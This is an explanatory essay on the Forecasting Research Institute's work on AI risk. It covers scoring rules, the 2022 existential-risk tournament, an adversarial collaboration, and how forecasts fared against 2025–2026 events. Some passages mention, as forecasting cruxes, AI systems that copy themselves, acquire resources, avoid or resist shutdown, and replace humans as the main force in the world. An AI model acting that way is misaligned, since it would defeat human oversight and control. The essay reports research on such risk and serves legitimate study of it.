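# The Forecasting Research Institute and the case for using forecasts in AI risk policy

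## What is the Forecasting Research Institute, and why does it think forecasts can help AI policy?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a nonprofit that collects probability forecasts on questions such as how fast artificial intelligence will advance and whether it will cause a catastrophe. It also studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful. FRI mainly questions two groups: experts in the relevant subject, and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments. According to *About FRI*, its work also covers biological weapons and nuclear risk, and includes conditional policy forecasts, which estimate what would follow if a government adopted a particular policy.

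The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched in December 2022 and announced a core team of six: Philip Tetlock, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is chief scientist. Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is research director, and Rosenberg, one of the founders, is chief executive. FRI's best-known study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, began before the organisation existed. In it, experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of human extinction and tried to change each other's minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he and Tetlock applied in the summer of 2021 for a grant to run the study.

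FRI's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It paid for Tetlock's planning work in October 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists a further $6,305,675 over three years, starting in December 2022, and in February 2025 the funder added $10,080,000 over three more. It gave a separate $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). With three smaller awards, including a $75,000 prize for the XPT write-up, the total is about $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy's staff also use forecasting themselves, often recording predictions about the grants they approve.

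### Where the idea comes from

Tetlock published his first large study of forecasting in 2005, as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as whether a multi-ethnic state would hold together or whether two countries would go to war. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock and his co-authors draw a narrower conclusion than the many people who cite the book as proof that experts do no better than guessing. The experts had no prize to win and no public reputation at stake, since Tetlock had to promise them anonymity before they would take part. The study measured how experts usually forecast, which may be a good deal worse than how well people can forecast when they try.

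The US intelligence community paid for a test of the latter. From 2011 to 2015 its research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a tournament in which five teams answered hundreds of questions about world events. A typical question, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most questions looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers picked ones where a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. Much of the later argument about FRI depends on how much these questions differ from asking for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100.

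Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the plain average of a control group by 60%. Because the team assigned its volunteers at random to different conditions, it could estimate where the advantage came from. Better recruits, training against common biases, and working in teams or prediction markets each contributed roughly 10%. The largest gain, 35%, came from an algorithm that took the crowd's average and pushed it closer to 0 or 100%.

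Each year the project also grouped the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Some of the experts the project consulted expected this to fail, because they thought the previous year's winners had mostly been lucky and would fall back toward the average. The superforecasters did not fall back, and in the second year their averaged forecasts beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Talent matters, but so do good teammates and perhaps being called a superforecaster. Tetlock and colleagues left open how well ordinary forecasters would have done if they had been given the same label.

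### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, meaning that rules fixed in advance give a definite yes or no. The IARPA tournament then used the Brier score. Count the event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the forecast, and square the result. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened was off by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04. Had the event not happened, the squared error would have been 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (The original version of the score adds up the errors on "yes" and on "no", which doubles all these figures.)

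Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely but considers reporting 100% to look bold. By her own estimate, she would score 0 four times out of five and 1 the other time, an average of 0.20. If she reports 80%, she expects a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. More generally, a person who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

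The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts that give very low probabilities to an event. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their scores are 0.980 and 0.998, although the first thought it ten times more likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore prefer a logarithmic rule for catastrophes. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so the two scores become −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who called the event impossible scores minus infinity. This helps with rare events that resolve, but not with human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

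### The argument for forecasts in policy

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wrote at its launch that "all decision-making implicitly relies on prediction", so better predictions should lead to better decisions. The premise is close to a truism, but the conclusion needs evidence, because an accurate forecast doesn't improve a decision if the official never reads it or would have made the same choice anyway. Karger applies the argument to AI, pointing out that participants in congressional hearings on the subject assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely state how big they think it is.

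Vague language lets experts avoid being shown wrong. At a conference panel in June 2026, Tetlock said that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He said prominent experts like such phrases because giving a number can at best preserve their status, and may lower it if they are wrong. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) describes a military plan that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

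Before FRI existed, Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasts carry more information when they are given as numbers than as words. They took 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and rounded the numbers to match common verbal expressions, including some that intelligence analysts are advised to use. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the claim that numbers carry more information has solid support, at least for the kind of question those forecasters faced.

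A probability is hard to interpret unless the question is clearly defined. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI's researchers reviewed writing on AI risk, they found definitions ranging from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. The researchers spent about six months writing definitions for the XPT, including about three pages on what would count as a catastrophe caused by AI. If two people read those three pages and still give probabilities of 1% and 20%, they disagree about the risk itself, and one of them will build a better track record on the questions that resolve.

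Tetlock hopes that forecasting tournaments will improve debate as well as record who was right. He and his colleagues suspect that people in polarised debates make more modest claims and listen more when events may soon prove them wrong in public. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017), published in *Science*, presents tournaments as a way to cool political disputes by holding people accountable for their accuracy. The XPT, which paid participants to debate extinction risks, was in part a test of this prediction about human behaviour.

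Karger also values forecasts as a common starting point for debate. Before the XPT, he says, many people who wanted a number for existential risk cited the table in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, which gave only Ord's estimates. Karger wanted a reference set from many people, so that someone entering a policy debate could say whether they were more or less worried than the experts, and explain why. He concedes that the experts and the superforecasters "might both be wrong". He compares the idea to inflation forecasting. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts of prices, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, and central bankers follow how they change. The comparison is fair for tracking beliefs but weaker on accuracy, because regular inflation figures show which forecasters were right, while a forecast for 2100 can't be checked in time to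 be useful.

FRI tries to address that problem by looking for short-term questions that bear on the long-term one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed that forecasters build "conditional trees", chains of nearer events leading to the outcome that people care about. In their invented example, forecasters put the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 at 45% if AI systems score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and at 10% if they don't. The programming question is worth asking because the growth forecast differs by 35 percentage points depending on the answer. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series wouldn't help, because its answer wouldn't change the forecast.

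The paper compares questions by their Evidence Ratio, which is the gap between the two average forecasts divided by the typical spread among forecasters within each branch. With a gap of 35 points and a spread of 10, the ratio is 3.5. A good question also needs a real chance of going either way. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change anyone's estimate of the risk of human extinction from nuclear war, but it is so unlikely that asking about it teaches forecasters almost nothing. FRI later adopted the terms "value of information" for how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their forecast, and "crux" for a question that would change it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the method on AI risk by asking experts to build the trees.

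It is unclear whether good cruxes for AI exist. Two camps can disagree about 2100 but expect much the same from the next five years, in which case no early result will favour either. Karger and colleagues predicted that policymakers would change their views faster when shown forecasts from high-ratio trees than from a haphazard collection of questions, and suggested randomised trials to test this.

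For questions that will not resolve for decades, they proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Two separate teams of strong forecasters each predict the other team's median answer and are scored within days. The hope is that a team that believes the other is careful and honest will predict the other's answer by making its own best guess about the truth. But they acknowledge that the two teams may agree because both made the same mistake. In their model, whose curves they call hypothetical, accuracy decays with the square root of the number of years ahead. A forecast 50 years out keeps about 13% of its short-term accuracy under their pessimistic assumption and 47% under their optimistic one. Weighing accuracy against the time a government needs to act, they guessed that forecasts would be most useful 5 to 10 years out under the pessimistic assumption and 20 to 40 years out under the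 optimistic one.

The last part of the argument is about using forecasts to choose policies. Forecasters estimate the chance of a disaster with and without a policy, and the difference is the policy's benefit. An official can then choose the policy with the most benefit per dollar, or the one with the largest benefit that fits the budget. These rules can lead to different choices. If a $1 million policy cuts a risk by 1 percentage point and a $100 million policy cuts it by 2, the first has more benefit per dollar, but an official who has $100 million and can choose only one should choose the second.

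Forecasts of what would happen if a policy were adopted can mislead, because governments do not adopt policies at random. If a country would halt AI training only after a frightening accident, then worlds with a halt are more dangerous, and the halt will look harmful. Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to imagine that the policy takes effect immediately, whatever the politics. This removes the bias, but the imagined event never occurs, so, as they acknowledge, nobody can ever objectively resolve these forecasts. So the part of the programme that would help an official most directly is also the hardest to check, and its credibility depends on forecasters' records on other questions. In the paper's illustration of the possible gains, ordinary expert advice cuts a 10% extinction risk to 8%, and the new methods together cut it to 5.7%, but Karger and colleagues chose the multipliers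 behind that result and describe them as guesswork.

By 2026 AI systems were getting close to the best human forecasters, and Tetlock told the Harvard Kennedy School panel that it felt strange to work so hard on human judgment when machines might soon match or pass it. Karger replied that the field should organise itself around usefulness. He said researchers tend to start from the academic literature, when they should start from "questions that policymakers actually care about" and ask how forecasting could help answer them. This is a change from the 2022 paper, which ranked questions by how much the answers would change other forecasters' predictions. A question can score very well on that measure even if no decision depends on it. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, gave the decision-maker's perspective on the same panel. She wanted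 prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", and a human to be responsible from there.

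## What did the 2022 tournament find about AI risk, and why did neither side persuade the other?

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to FRI's full report, although some of FRI's forum posts swap the two figures. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. Another 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risk. The expert forecasts on AI below come from the AI specialists.

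The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, FRI mixed the teams, and the two groups debated each other for the first time. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and written reasoning, and its members could revise their own forecasts once more.

FRI paid participants for both accuracy and persuasion. For dates after 2030, it scored them on how well they predicted the answers of both experts and superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had reason to persuade and understand others, but much less reason to change their own long-run forecasts, because they could be rewarded for predicting the other group's answer while still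 thinking it was wrong.

### What the two groups predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive. Its definition of extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the figures for AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's report on a later study.

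| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pathogens and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement on AI probably reflected a more general difference in pessimism.

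Both groups thought AI much less likely to kill everyone than to kill a tenth of humanity. Many teams pointed out that 5,000 survivors, the tournament's cutoff for extinction, is a very small number. About two million people live in the Sahara, and these teams argued that an AI fighting humanity for control would have little reason to hunt down isolated villages that posed no threat. Those who gave higher estimates replied that an AI might build or release an engineered pathogen. The teams also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century. Doubters argued that current methods would need a fundamental breakthrough and that enthusiasts had been wrong before.

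A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much of the gap came from disagreement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. FRI asked participants to assume that AGI, meaning roughly cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The starting figure is below 0.38% because not everyone answered the survey.) The median for the 20 or so AI experts who replied rose from 2% to 6%, so it went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. For extinction by 2200, the experts' median was 7% and the superforecasters' was 3%. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance, so timing clearly mattered to them, but most of the disagreement about this century remained when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. The ratios are only rough, because few experts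 replied and the survey didn't define extinction in detail.

The two groups agreed much more about the near future. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. They also agreed to some extent on priorities. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

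Few people changed their minds during the tournament. According to the announcement, this was true even among the most active participants, although there was money on offer for persuading others. FRI's researchers had expected people who spent months exchanging arguments to change their views more, and they called the result a puzzle.

### Who took part, and how hard they tried

One possible explanation is recruitment. FRI contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.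 A different sample of AI researchers might well have given a lower median.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, also found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. That could be because the arguments for AI risk are convincing, or because people who are already worried seek them out. Recruitment explains fairly well why the XPT's two groups started so far apart, but less well why they stayed apart, since the superforecasters spent months among people who knew the arguments.

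Dropout may have made the expert group even more unusual. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for a busy academic, so the reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. This is plausible, but FRI still listed personality as a subject for future research when it published its follow-up study.

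Several participants said the tournament wore them out. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He described his teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that comment threads could settle complicated disagreements and had wanted to set up calls. A third noted that by the time the experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been participating for months and FRI no longer required them to post. He later said he thought other reasons for the stalemate were stronger.

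Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the debate was spread too thinly across 59 questions. He was also unprepared for skeptics, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote him admitting that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who saw recent AI progress as hype. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them.

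The tournament must have lost some good arguments to fatigue, but fatigue probably wasn't the main reason that views didn't move, since even the most active participants hardly changed theirs.

### Did people look for evidence that they were right?

FRI researchers Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later proposed a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence about the future as probability theory recommends, but less so if they were ordinary reasoners looking to confirm what they already believed. Participants have less reason to resist that habit on a question about 2100, because no early result can embarrass them.

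As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Both findings fit the theory, but the first has a simpler explanation. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous around 2060 will make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without being biased. The overestimates are harder to explain without bias, since those participants could see other people's forecasts for months and were offered a cash reward for predicting them correctly.

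FRI also found that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This seems to be only weak support for the superforecasters, because their advantage came from predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so they may have known what the others would say.

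The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that have since resolved, so neither side could ask the other to defer to its track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

### A second attempt, with fewer people and more talking

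In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with 22 people, using a method called adversarial collaboration. Opponents work together under a moderator, show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran the study and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. The sample therefore can't show how common either view is, but it does answer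 the complaint that nobody in the XPT could make a proper case for concern.

The format also dealt with several of the participants' complaints. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and FRI moderated about 35 of them. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century might be the most important in history. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

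This time the main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The debate explained little of even that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Only one cited something close to an argument from the other side, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, not counting one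 who corrected a typing error, but the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely convert participants to the other side's view either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and the other 41% or so said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run a study together and look at the results, while FRI's participants were arguing about what would happen by 2100, which they couldn't yet check.

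### Testing four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues set out four hypotheses about the disagreement: the two sides hadn't understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or their views of the world differed well beyond AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persisted because the two sides misunderstood each other. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched. For example, both sides knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that the case for worry was too theoretical. They also knew that the concerned group thought nobody had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and that competition would make developers careless.

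The skeptics could repeat most of the concerned group's arguments, but they may not have grasped the first one, that survival would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that this argument is missing from the skeptics' account of the concerned view. The omission matters because the skeptics' own first argument was that *extinction* would require many things to go wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps gives a small number either way, so a forecaster's estimate depends heavily on which outcome they treat as the one that needs explaining.

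To test the second hypothesis, FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and studied four at greater length. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would worry more after such a finding, because they wanted demonstrations instead of theory, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

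Yet FRI calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The middle pair of opponents disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and FRI expected them to disagree by about 21.5 points once the question resolved.

Arithmetic explains part of this. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A forecaster with a very low estimate can therefore expect to change it only slightly, though surprising evidence could still change it a lot. The 5% figure also covers only one question at a time. FRI did not ask what people would think if several alarming things happened together, so the evidence that arrives by 2030 could narrow the gap by much more.

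The two sides also needed different evidence to change their minds. The concerned group's best cruxes were about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic growth and many of the usual milestones in AI capabilities were weak cruxes. Even a shared question might not resolve much of the disagreement, because the two sides could interpret it differently. When asked whether an AI would resist being shut down, a worried forecaster might picture it defying governments, while a skeptic might picture a trivial incident that technically met the rules.

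### A thousand years, and two starting points

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and human well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median forecast was a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms, and the skeptics' was 30%.

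This result is easy to overstate, because the question covers more than ten times as many years and includes many outcomes that people would survive. Widening the range of harms makes little difference on its own. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. But the result does show that the skeptics did not consider AI harmless. They also expected it to become highly capable, giving a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, close to the concerned group's 88%.

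The two groups disagreed about how quickly AI would gain power after overtaking people at most mental work. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. On those figures, the skeptics expected people to stay in charge for more than three centuries after AI had overtaken them. Some explained that an AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. FRI considers this explanation only preliminary. The lack of a fuller one seems to be the most important gap in the study, because a skeptic who moved the 2450 date three centuries earlier would have to reconsider the risk from AI this century.

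The fourth hypothesis also found some support. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the continents, and saw no reason to expect that something much cleverer than people would treat people better. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

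Readers of FRI's summary argued about whether this last difference is one of worldview. One thought it followed from the positions themselves, because a skeptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain why it will come. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He took the argument's failure to persuade a group of clever people with excellent records as a strong sign that it wasn't good enough. He added that people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in the argument, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history.

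That second reply has some force, but it relies heavily on the superforecasters' records on short-run geopolitical questions. Forecasters who habitually predict slow change will do very well on such questions, whether or not that habit works for a new technology over 80 years. It would also help to know whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on other subjects or only on this one, which FRI has suggested studying.

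One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that if people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something, though the researchers could not rule out simple conformity.

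## Can forecasts of AI catastrophe be trusted?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's shorter-run questions had resolved, covering AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The figures below are the probabilities each group had given to four AI outcomes that occurred.

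| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000.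 Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would also have done better on AI and worse on climate technology. The four AI results also aren't independent tests, because the same improvements in language models raised most of the scores.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between a median participant and a slightly above-average one. This difference was not statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

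However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two mechanical rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. FRI attributes this to many questions being about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but the median only weakly outperformed the no-change rule and didn't outperform the trend line. An official who wants a near-term forecast should therefore ask for the group's median and also look at the trend, though human extinction has no trend to extend.

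### Why the missing correlation matters most

FRI found no statistically significant correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk for any of the risks it examined. All the correlations were close to zero.

FRI has so far found no link between forecasts on questions that have resolved and forecasts about 2100. This is a bigger problem for its argument than the missed benchmarks, because forecasters who underestimated AI can learn from that error, but the case for listening to anyone about 2100 depends on such a link.

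A link may still exist. The participants were similar in skill, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and the questions covered only three years. The next large batch resolves in 2030 and includes some on which the two groups disagree more. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI says it still wants to identify the most accurate members of LEAP, its newer panel, and see what they believe about other topics.

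### Two Millennium Prize problems in one autumn

Some of LEAP's forecasts can already be compared with the events of 2026. In August and September 2025, FRI asked panellists for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

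AI systems then contributed to two solutions within 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a case in which the standard equations for moving fluids break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* describes the case as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed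 it the next day.

The resolution rules make it hard to tell whether the median expert was badly wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If humans and AI worked together, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without reports from the institute, the question resolves as "No".

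The Clay Mathematics Institute recognises a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. The process took more than seven years for the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, found these conditions when he read the detailed rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

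On Mayland's reading, neither solution can count before the autumn of 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "No". The 2030 question remains open. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026)). In December the Clay Institute called the proof historic but said that a computer check alone does not satisfy its rules, because mathematicians must also understand the argument (AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026)). A "Yes" could come sooner, because LEAP's wording requires a report that a solution exists and doesn't mention the prize.

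The specialists might also have to decide how much the AI contributed. That looks easier for Navier–Stokes, where agents produced the proof, although Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions rumours about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denied. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge says that he steered the search himself and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

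So a forecaster who gave 2% for 2027 will probably get an excellent Brier score. Some panellists gave low figures because of the two-year wait. Others thought that current AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all", as one expert put it, or that it would need an entirely new design. The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, though another company solved it. Panellists who gave low figures because they misjudged AI will probably score as well as those who read the rules carefully. Precise rules make a forecast checkable, but here they also make the official answer different from the one a policymaker would want.

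LEAP also asked about FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems, many of which would take a doctoral student days. The question covers only the benchmark's first three levels of difficulty. The best AI system had solved 19% of the problems in April 2025. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The median member of the public expected 50%. AI systems helped to settle two Millennium Prize problems four years before that deadline, so the forecast of 75% looks cautious, but only scores on those three levels can confirm that.

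Together with the XPT's results, this suggests that forecasters of every kind have tended to underestimate AI's progress in mathematics. That doesn't imply that their estimates of extinction risk are too low by a similar factor. In the XPT's follow-up survey, superforecasters who assumed AGI had arrived by 2070 still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

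In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object to using extinction forecasts in policy, even if the forecasters are skilled and honest. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. In their view, a probability can provide that justification only if the forecaster can explain where it came from. They consider three possible sources and reject each for AI extinction.

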